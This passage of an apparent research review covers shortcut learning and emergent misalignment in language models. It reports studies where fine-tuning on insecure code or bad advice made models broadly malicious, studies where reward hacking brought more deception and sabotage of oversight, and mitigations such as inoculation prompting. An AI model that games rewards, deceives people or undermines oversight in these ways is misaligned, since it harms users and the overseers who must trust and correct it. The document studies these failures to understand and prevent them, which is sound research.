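Dorn found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. Subtle features of the environment seemed to determine which goal an agent pursued at a given moment, often for no obvious reason.

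### Competing rules in language models

Clear examples of misgeneralised goals in language models have been hard to find. In the discussion under *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, an Alignment Forum post about Shah and colleagues' paper, one of the researchers recalls testing whether a model that summarised news would learn to state facts as a goal in itself. Given essays without such facts, the model sometimes made some up, but mostly it behaved strangely.

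Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested this choice more cleanly in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on mathematics problems with a reward that required the final answer in a box, a standard mathematical notation. The prompts also asked for a box, so the data fit both "use a box" and "use the requested format". They then asked the model to put its answer after four hash signs instead. It had followed this instruction 95 percent of the time before training, so it already had the intended concept, "use the requested format".

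In four of five runs, compliance fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the answers that ignored the request were in a box. In the fifth run, compliance rose by 2.5 points. Compliance also fell in the same four runs when Chang and colleagues reworded the request, so the difference between runs did not depend on one phrasing. There was almost no corresponding effect on accuracy when a program that accepted either format graded the answers. The models could still solve the problems but followed the wrong rule for reporting the answer.

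Training on the hash format did not similarly damage the models' ability to follow requests for a box, which all the trained models did at least 99.5 percent of the time. Chang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the effect of training depends partly on how familiar the model already is with a format. When OLMo 2 was tested with JSON and XML as the competing formats, it followed more than 97 percent of requests at the start, and training caused almost no interference. The effect also occurs without rewards, since ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions reversed the preferred format when Chang and colleagues changed only the marker before the final answer.

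A model can also learn the wrong condition for using a tool. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the same Qwen model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, with access to web search and a Python interpreter. They added a tag to every factual question but to none of the mathematics problems. The model could therefore learn to search either when a question needed it or when it saw the tag. The table shows how often it searched on new mathematics problems, with and without the tag.

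| Tag on the factual questions in training | School mathematics: with / without | Harder mathematics: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 40.1% / 0.9% | 22.6% / 2.7% |
| The word "REFERENCE" | 21.3% / 1.2% | 9.5% / 1.8% |
| Instruction on where to put the answer | 9.5% / 0.0% | 23.4% / 1.7% |
| Header from a Python notebook | 1.3% / 0.8% | 5.3% / 1.8% |

Accuracy on school mathematics was 83 percent with the web index label and 84 percent without it. A reward for correct answers therefore does little to reduce needless searching, and a developer who measures only accuracy would hardly notice it.

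The notebook header is as conspicuous as the web index label and appeared just as regularly, but it had little effect. This difference is hard to explain by ease of extraction. The model probably linked the label to searching because of what the label means, which it would have learned in earlier training.

Tags on the mathematics problems did not lead the model to use Python on factual questions, even when the tags suggested code. The model had improved at factual questions during training but not at mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. If so, more capable models would be more susceptible. However, Yang and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and Chang and colleagues' fifth run shows how much results can vary when training is repeated.

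In another experiment with the instruction on where to put the answer, the shortcut remained when 80 percent of the tagged questions were factual but largely disappeared at 70 percent. It also disappeared when a second model judged whether each tool call was necessary and training subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. This penalty makes the intended concept part of the training signal, but Yang and colleagues report its effect only for mathematics problems, so the result doesn't show that the model still searched when a factual question required it.

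A competing goal can also come from earlier training rather than the latest reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language model agent in a grid with a key but no door to open. The key still influenced the agent's behaviour, perhaps because the model associated keys with progress in games. The experiment did not vary the model's training, so this explanation is a conjecture.

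### What follows for larger models

Together, these experiments suggest that a large model may learn from rewarded training to act on a condition that merely accompanied the intended one, even if it followed the intended one beforehand. They don't show that such a model has a lasting goal. Choosing a format or calling a search engine is a narrow habit, and none of these studies tested whether a language model would pursue the same unintended outcome by different means in new situations. The maze experiments came closer to testing this, but their agents had never learned a language.

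Comparisons between released models are less informative about competing goals, because training changes many things at once. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that the version with more reinforcement learning exploited flaws in its tasks 32 to 170 percent more often. The increase could come from a new goal or from greater skill at finding flaws. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), researchers deliberately left a loophole in the reward, and the model learned to exploit it and lost its reasoning ability. The data in that study were not ambiguous, because the reward favoured the shortcut.

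*Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, cites work by Fu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made models depend less on spurious correlations. But in the paper's own tests, changes to irrelevant parts of a mathematics prompt still altered the probabilities a model gave to the words of a fixed answer.

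## Narrow training that teaches a broad concept

Most of the models described so far learned a simpler rule than their trainers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported models that learned something much broader than their training data showed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other chat models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for a flaw, and the answers did not mention one.

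After this training, the models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another language model judges whether each answer is harmful and whether it is coherent. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming.

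### The same code with a different request

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure code with two control datasets.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Harmful answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | working code | flawed code, with no warning | yes |
| Secure | working code | secure code | almost none |
| Educational | flawed code, for a legitimate purpose such as teaching | the same flawed code | almost none |

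The insecure and educational datasets have the same answers, so the flawed code alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it changes what the answer implies about the assistant. Someone who gives a teacher the flawed code she asked for is being helpful, while someone who slips the same flaw into a customer's program is not.

Giordani looked for this difference in the gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights. In the Qwen coding model, gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. However, he subtracted the average gradient before comparing them. If he averaged over both datasets, the subtraction itself would make the two groups point in opposite directions on average, and any consistent difference in the wording of the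 requests could have separated them.

Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the educational control data seven times and again saw almost no harmful answers to the ordinary questions. But when they placed the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials "for legitimate purposes only", 7.1 percent of the answers were harmful. With the same note, GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave them only 0.3 percent of the time. In GPT-4.1, at least, the legitimate reason had confined the broad change to prompts that resembled the training requests rather than preventing it.

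### A broad rule that fits narrow data

The insecure code fits both the rule "write flawed code when someone asks for code" and the rule "act with malice". Every training request is for code, so the data are ambiguous between the two rules. A question about making money quickly is a conflict example, because a model following the narrow rule would give an ordinary answer and one following the broad rule would give a harmful one.

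If the trainers wanted the model only to write flawed code, malice is a shortcut, and *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one. But malice is far more abstract than word overlap or length. The fine-tuning data contain nothing about Nazis or medicine, so the model can't have learned malice from them and must have already had some such concept.

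Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect advice in any one of these areas, but not after training on correct advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

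Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model again became broadly misaligned. A reward is one number per answer, so it carries much less information than a written example. They concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text and ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after the harmful fine-tuning. From the top 1,000, they kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the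 model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the persona comes from human writing, but it doesn't establish that those documents created the features.

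*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* presents a stronger version of the persona account. In it, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers written in the voice of an evil character. These models became much more misaligned than models trained on incorrect advice, and their MMLU scores hardly changed. But the evil character's answers show malice directly, so the model had less to infer. The incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment in this study, although it came from Wang and colleagues' dataset. Smaller models or a different scoring method might explain the discrepancy.

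Giordani argues instead that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the model's earlier alignment training, so it goes back to behaving like the base model. In one of his examples, the base model and the misaligned model gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the aligned model gave it a much lower one. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the full explanation. They repeated their supervised fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. That version had no safety training to wear away, though it had still learned to act as a helpful assistant.

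### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. One possible reason is that a broad rule such as "act with malice" needs no condition. A narrow rule such as "write flawed code but otherwise behave normally" requires the model to separate coding from everything else, and nothing in the training data encourages that separation.

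Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain this mathematically by assuming that the gradient from each training example is the sum of a persona part and a task part. The persona part always points in the same direction and varies only in strength. The task part varies in direction because code can be insecure in many ways, and learning to write one kind of flaw does little to teach the model another.

Let *a* be the average strength of the persona part and *m* the overall size of the average task part. If the task part is spread evenly over *r* directions, its strength in any one of them is at most *m*/√*r*. With 16 kinds of flaw, that is a quarter of *m*. The persona part isn't divided in this way, so it can dominate the total change in the weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the overlap between the strongest direction of that change and the true persona direction is at least

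1 − 2*m* / (*a*√*r*),

minus an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. An overlap of 1 means the two directions coincide. If *a* is five times *m* and *r* is 16, the overlap is at least about 0.9.

They used this result to obtain a narrow solution:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, which makes it broadly misaligned.
2. In each of the weight matrices being trained, find the strongest direction of change, *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are vectors of length 1.
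3. Discard the changes and start again from the original model. At every step, replace the gradient *g* with *g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*)*uv*ᵀ, which removes the part that lies along that direction.

In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the misalignment on general questions and kept 98 percent of what ordinary fine-tuning had achieved on the coding task. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. A narrow solution therefore exists and is almost as good at the task. The broad solution's main advantage must be that training reaches it more easily.

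In this account, the broad solution is more efficient because one change to the weights helps with every example. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), citing earlier work by Turner and colleagues, suggest that it may also be more stable. The efficiency argument assumes much of what it needs to explain, since the proof requires *a* to be much larger than *m*. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues justify this by arguing that a malicious coder is surprising to the model, and that surprising data produce large gradients. They add that safety training should make this persona even more surprising. If so, models with safety training should have become more misaligned than models without it, but Wang and colleagues found no meaningful difference after supervised fine-tuning, and found that the safety-trained models became less misaligned than the others after reinforcement learning.

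### How general the change is

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fine-tuned model's change in behaviour depends much more on the training data than the word "persona" suggests, since that word implies malicious behaviour whatever the subject. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each of 822 varied prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

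That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating it. For three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

Format also mattered, since the misalignment rate fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as Python functions or insecure code as advice. They also compared the directions in a model's activations that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its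 rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent. The different kinds of bad data evidently do not all strengthen a single "malice" direction.

Li and colleagues also told the original models to act evil. With this instruction, distance from the training data had almost no correlation with harmfulness on average, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning does not simply switch on an evil persona. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. In Olmo, the correlation was almost the same as with fine-tuning, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

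How easily a model recovers also depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and first found that 40 examples of good advice made it behave well again, after which further bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The model had apparently used length to tell good advice from bad, as the reward models had done.

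### When models learn to exploit a reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in how it is calculated, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests but doesn't solve the problem. Like writing insecure code, it could teach a model either a narrow trick or a general willingness to cheat.

The results vary with the training and the definition of misalignment. GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned when Tan and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples of reward hacking collected by Taylor and colleagues. Similar examples without hacking did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that had hacked rewards on real coding tasks, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight. Their definition covered only malicious intent and illegal or unethical suggestions, so a model could become less honest without counting as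 broadly misaligned.

The most realistic case comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported in 2025 that reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning led to emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human preferences left the model misaligned only in some contexts. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed greatly reduced the misalignment, even though the model could still earn rewards by hacking.

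### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

This method is called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues introduced it in *Inoculation Prompting* at about the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title. The trainer adds to the training prompts an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction when testing the model.

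Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the model learned to do both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from reward hacking, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. It also reduced the misalignment from a dataset in which the assistant professed harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on that dataset without the instruction had produced some broad misalignment, whereas training on popular tastes had not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model links unpopular tastes with malice and that the instruction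 accounts for the link.

How well an inoculation prompt works depends on its meaning. A prompt stating that the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish, although a matching prompt for capital letters, "You are Alice", worked less well.

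The instruction probably works by making the answers less surprising to the model. Suppose an answer depends on a single choice, and the model gives the malicious option a probability *p*. Training on that option raises its score in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.9, then 1 − *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the example does much less to make the model malicious in general.

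Wichers and colleagues showed that the method also works against an ordinary shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. They recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut by instructing the model, only during training, to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambiance. Prompts that brought out the shortcut more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it (a correlation of 0.90). For reward hacking, flattery and toxic replies, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

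The method is sensitive to wording. In an experiment on models agreeing with a user's mistakes in mathematics, Wichers and colleagues found that the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but that replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

Inoculation can also leave the behaviour tied to the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, the resulting models almost never said they were Hitler. With the training prompt they nearly always did, and they often did so even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The models seem to have linked the behaviour partly to the words the two prompts share. If they had treated the training prompt as a reason for the behaviour, the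 opposite instruction should have prevented it.

Training a model on its own answers reduces this problem. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was repeated after training, about 12 percent of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 22 percent if it had trained on another model's. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variant of the prompt or one with the opposite meaning.

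### Pretrained concept or easy feature

One reading of these results is that concepts from pretraining steer how a model generalises. Another is that malice is just another feature that is easy to extract and fits the data, as word overlap was for BERT. Both can be true, because pretraining makes abstract features easy to extract, but the first reading implies that the meaning of the data should matter more. The educational control and the failure of the placebo prompt both favour the first reading, since small changes in meaning had large effects while the answers stayed the same.

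But harmfulness was among the weakest features in the contests between text features, where the model had to tell two classes of text apart. Every answer in the insecure code data is flawed, so the model can't use a surface cue to separate good answers from bad ones.

Dubiński and colleagues created that contrast by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the model the eight standard questions, with and without a system prompt to format its answer as a Python string.

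| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Both readings seem partly right. The concept still shaped the broad behaviour the models learned, but a superficial, easily extracted cue now largely determined when they showed it.

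The same thing happened with data that differed only in subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that were safe except for the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, which contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, compared with none to someone bored on a road trip.

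## What happens to the intended concept inside the fine-tuned model

A concept can be available in three senses: a probe can read it, it governs behaviour before fine-tuning, or a little more training brings it back. A concept can be available in one sense but not another. A model may carry information that it never uses, and fine-tuning may damage a concept that the model had before.

### What a probe's success leaves open

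A probe learns from its own labelled examples, so it may learn the property itself instead of reading it from the model. Researchers can check for this with a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They train the probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random part of speech for each word. If the probe does well on these too, as it did in Voita and Titov's experiment, it must be able to memorise words. A control task estimates how much of the success is due to the probe, but it can't show whether the model uses the information.

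Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used control datasets to test whether models use the information that probes find in them. They kept only the MNLI pairs, about 70,000, in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these data, so it can't help a model predict the labels. They trained several networks on the pairs, froze them, and trained a probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences. The tensed words in the probe's test did not occur in its training data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

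For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. It was right 82.9 percent of the time when the same network had trained on an equal number of ordinary MNLI pairs. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, since accuracy on tense fell from 82 to 61 percent with random starting vectors. BERT is much more complex than these networks and gains far more from pretraining, so probes will probably find many properties in BERT that play no part in its entailment decisions.

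A causal intervention tests more directly whether the model uses the concept. The researcher changes the model's activations or weights and observes whether its answers change. If removing the information about subjects and objects doesn't change any of the entailment labels, the model wasn't using that information. It might still learn to use it from a few examples, but only further training can test that.

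Singh tried to infer use from probes alone, by comparing the direction that a probe uses for the task with the direction that another probe uses for the shortcut. If **w**ₜ and **w**ₛ are the two probes' weight vectors, his measure is

|**w**ₜ · **w**ₛ| / (‖**w**ₜ‖ ‖**w**ₛ‖),

which is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. In one sentiment task, he put "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. Probes could easily read the prefix from the fine-tuned models, but the measure stayed below 0.01, and Singh concluded that a shortcut kept separate from the task does limited harm.

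Singh's results for Llama don't fit this well. When 99 percent of the training sentences had the matching prefix, Llama was 30 points less accurate on sentences without one. That gap is twice the one for word overlap in MNLI, where the two directions were closer together. He also penalized alignment between the directions during training, which raised accuracy on shortcut-free data by exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of two models and two other shortcuts. He used one random seed throughout, so these gains need to be replicated.

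### The same model before and after fine-tuning

The second sense of availability requires a model that can attempt the task without fine-tuning. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, obtained one by turning entailment into predicting a hidden word, which RoBERTa-large had learned to do in pretraining. They joined the two sentences with a question mark and a hidden word, as in "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned." They took RoBERTa's most probable word as its answer, counting "yes" as "entailment", "maybe" as "neutral" and "no" as "contradiction".

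They tested the model in this form, fine-tuned it on up to 512 examples per label, and tested it again. They did the same with Quora's paraphrase data and with SNLI, an older entailment dataset. Each challenge set in the table contains pairs for which word overlap is a misleading cue.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
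| Its challenge set, HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| Quora paraphrases (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| Its challenge set, PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Its challenge set, the Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the ordinary scores but lowered all three challenge scores. On HANS, median accuracy fell below 10 percent on the misleading overlap pairs, while accuracy on the valid pairs reached 100 percent.

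This is modest evidence for availability in the behavioural sense. RoBERTa's score of 62.6 on HANS is above chance, so it must have distinguished valid from misleading pairs to some extent before fine-tuning. But it scored only 51 percent on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33, and it avoided the shortcut partly because it had no consistent way of answering.

The small training set probably explains much of the harm. McCoy and colleagues found that about one MNLI pair in 1,500 contradicts the overlap heuristic, so 512 examples per label would contain about one counterexample. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all of MNLI, it scored 77 on HANS, compared with 62.6 for the untuned model. The two fine-tuning studies set up the task differently, but together they suggest that fine-tuning on a little data weakens the intended behaviour, while fine-tuning on much more data, which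 includes more of the rare counterexamples, strengthens it.

The penalty in the last column discourages the weights from moving far from their pretrained values. Utama and colleagues minimised

α*L* + (1 − α)(λ/2) Σᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where *L* is the ordinary loss, θᵢ is a weight during fine-tuning and θᵢ\* is its pretrained value. This kept about two thirds of what HANS accuracy would otherwise have lost, and cost 1.6 points on MNLI. Freezing the lower 18 layers kept slightly more on HANS but cost nearly 8 points on MNLI, and it made the Scramble score worse.

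### Retraining only the last layer

Utama and colleagues prevented some of the damage but did not examine what remained in the model after ordinary fine-tuning. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) examined this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, using deep feature reweighting. A classifier's earlier layers turn the input into a vector, and the last layer computes the label from a weighted sum of that vector's entries. The researchers fine-tuned a model as usual, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on held-out data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

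They reported worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In MNLI, for instance, the shortcut was a negation word in the hypothesis, which often accompanies contradictions. The three labels, each with or without a negation word, make six groups.

| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary fine-tuning | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird in a photograph | background | 68.9 | 91.1 |
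| Hair colour in a portrait | gender | 44.0 | 89.4 |
| Toxic comments | mention of a social or religious group | 61.0 | 78.8 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | negation in the hypothesis | 67.5 | 72.6 |

A model trained throughout to do well on its worst group scored 73.5 on MNLI and 80.4 on toxic comments, little better than the ordinary models with a new last layer. The ordinary models therefore represented the intended concept almost as well, but their last layers gave it too little weight. Training for longer sometimes made a model rely more on the shortcut but hardly changed how well it did with a new last layer.

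These results support the claim that the intended concept is available, in the sense that retraining can recover it. They are stronger evidence for this than Min and colleagues' results with exchanged subjects and objects, because the retraining began from a model that had already learned the shortcut. The retraining also left the earlier layers unchanged, so it could only use what those layers already computed.

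These results don't establish that the concept came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a new last layer on models that had not been fine-tuned. For birds, one such model scored 88.2, compared with 92.9 after fine-tuning, so it already had nearly all of what it needed. For entailment, BERT-base scored only 37.4 before fine-tuning and 73.8 after, and DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, went from 61.8 to 84.8. Fine-tuning on MNLI evidently taught these models much of what the new last layer used, while also teaching them the shortcut.

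BERT may have had the relevant grammar despite its low starting score. The last layer takes as input a single vector for the whole sentence pair, and pretraining does little to make that vector encode whether one sentence entails the other. Tenney and colleagues' probe, by contrast, predicted semantic roles from the vectors of individual words.

Some of the intended concept can also disappear before the last layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, a 2025 study of image classifiers, found that earlier layers usually contributed more to encoding the shortcut, while later layers lost the intended feature. The pattern varied with the dataset and the type of network, so a repair confined to one part of the network won't work in every case.

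### Old abilities under a thin layer of change

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) could examine the changes more closely because they chose what their model learned in pretraining. They trained a small transformer on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks that included counting a given letter. In one version, the letter was *a* in 99.9 percent of the counting problems and *b* in the other 0.1 percent. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b* in strings that had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the data fit both "count *b*" and "count *a* and add one".

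The fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the second rule worked, and it could no longer count *a*'s, its original task. Jain and colleagues then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve its counting of *a*'s. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and made the model worse at the new task. A probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the activations. Fine-tuning had apparently left the old computation in place and added a small correction at the end, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". This held when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, but at a tenth the probe became less accurate.

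This is causal evidence that an ability can survive fine-tuning even when the model's behaviour suggests it is gone. But the ability that survived was counting *a*, which the shortcut depends on. The intended concept was counting *b*, which the model had hardly practised. The pruning therefore doesn't show that BERT can judge entailment correctly but has that ability masked by a few neurons that track word overlap.

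Another version of the experiment is closer to BERT's situation. When 30 percent of the counting problems in pretraining were about *b*, the model learned to count *b* correctly even if most of the fine-tuning strings fit the shortcut, as long as some did not. Its accuracy was low when fine-tuning began, so the concept was at best partly available in its behaviour, but that was enough to change which rule it adopted.

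Jain and colleagues also tested recovery in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists. Afterward, 12 percent of its stories contained a twist, as judged by another language model, which was the same rate as for a model that had never seen stories with twists. They then trained both story-writing models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists 56 percent of the time and the other 31 percent, so the fine-tuned model had kept some of its ability to write them.

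Recovery may become harder if fine-tuning goes on long enough. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several equivalent written forms. In the main experiment each symbol had six forms, and the fine-tuning data used only three of them. The omitted forms soon fell from half of the model's output to almost nothing.

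The model could still process those forms correctly, however. When one appeared earlier in a string, the model represented it in nearly the same way as an equivalent form and predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. This ability began to fail only after orders of magnitude more training. The time until the model stopped generating the omitted forms was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until it could no longer process them correctly was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.

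Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random drift in the weights from noisy updates. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values, much as Utama and colleagues' penalty does, delayed or prevented the loss. They found a similar pattern in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. These experiments limit the claim that concepts survive fine-tuning, but none of them involved a shortcut, so they don't show how long an intended concept lasts after a model stops using it.

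### Separating task and shortcut in the update

If fine-tuning adds a small change to a mostly intact model, a researcher might be able to remove the part of the change that carries the shortcut. Let Δ*W* be the fine-tuned weights of one layer minus the original ones. Its singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple changes,

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

where each *v* is a direction in the layer's input, the matching *u* is a direction in its output, and the sizes σ run from largest to smallest.

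In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) kept only the first terms of this sum and tested the model without further training. They did this with three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tasks. The table shows the percentage by which this reduced the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that don't.

| Model | Toxic comments | MNLI | Fact checking | Quora paraphrases |
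|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 68 | 41 | 42 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 42 | 23 | 34 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60 | 45 | 44 | 38 |

In each case, Sun and Troitskii kept between 5 and 20 percent of the terms and lost less than 2 points of accuracy. Keeping the smallest terms or a random selection worked less well on toxic comments, so it matters which terms are kept. The method itself needs no labels for the shortcut, but they needed those labels to choose how many terms to keep, because they picked the number that reduced the gap most.

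Sun and Troitskii propose that the broad patterns of the task go into the largest terms and the less consistent shortcuts into the smallest. If so, the fine-tuned model still uses the intended concept and can recover without new examples. Alternatively, discarding terms may just move the model back towards its original state, which would be evidence only about the concept before fine-tuning. They say they can't separate the two effects on their natural datasets.

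In one artificial case, the second explanation is clearly right. Sun and Troitskii put a marker before every negative film review and none before positive ones. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker and got only about 51 percent of a balanced test right. As they discarded more of the update, accuracy rose towards 87 percent, the original model's score. They also tried training with LoRA, which restricts each update to a small number of directions from the start, but without the same benefit. On toxic comments, the LoRA models stayed close to the ordinary fine-tuned model and kept a large gap, however many directions they were allowed.

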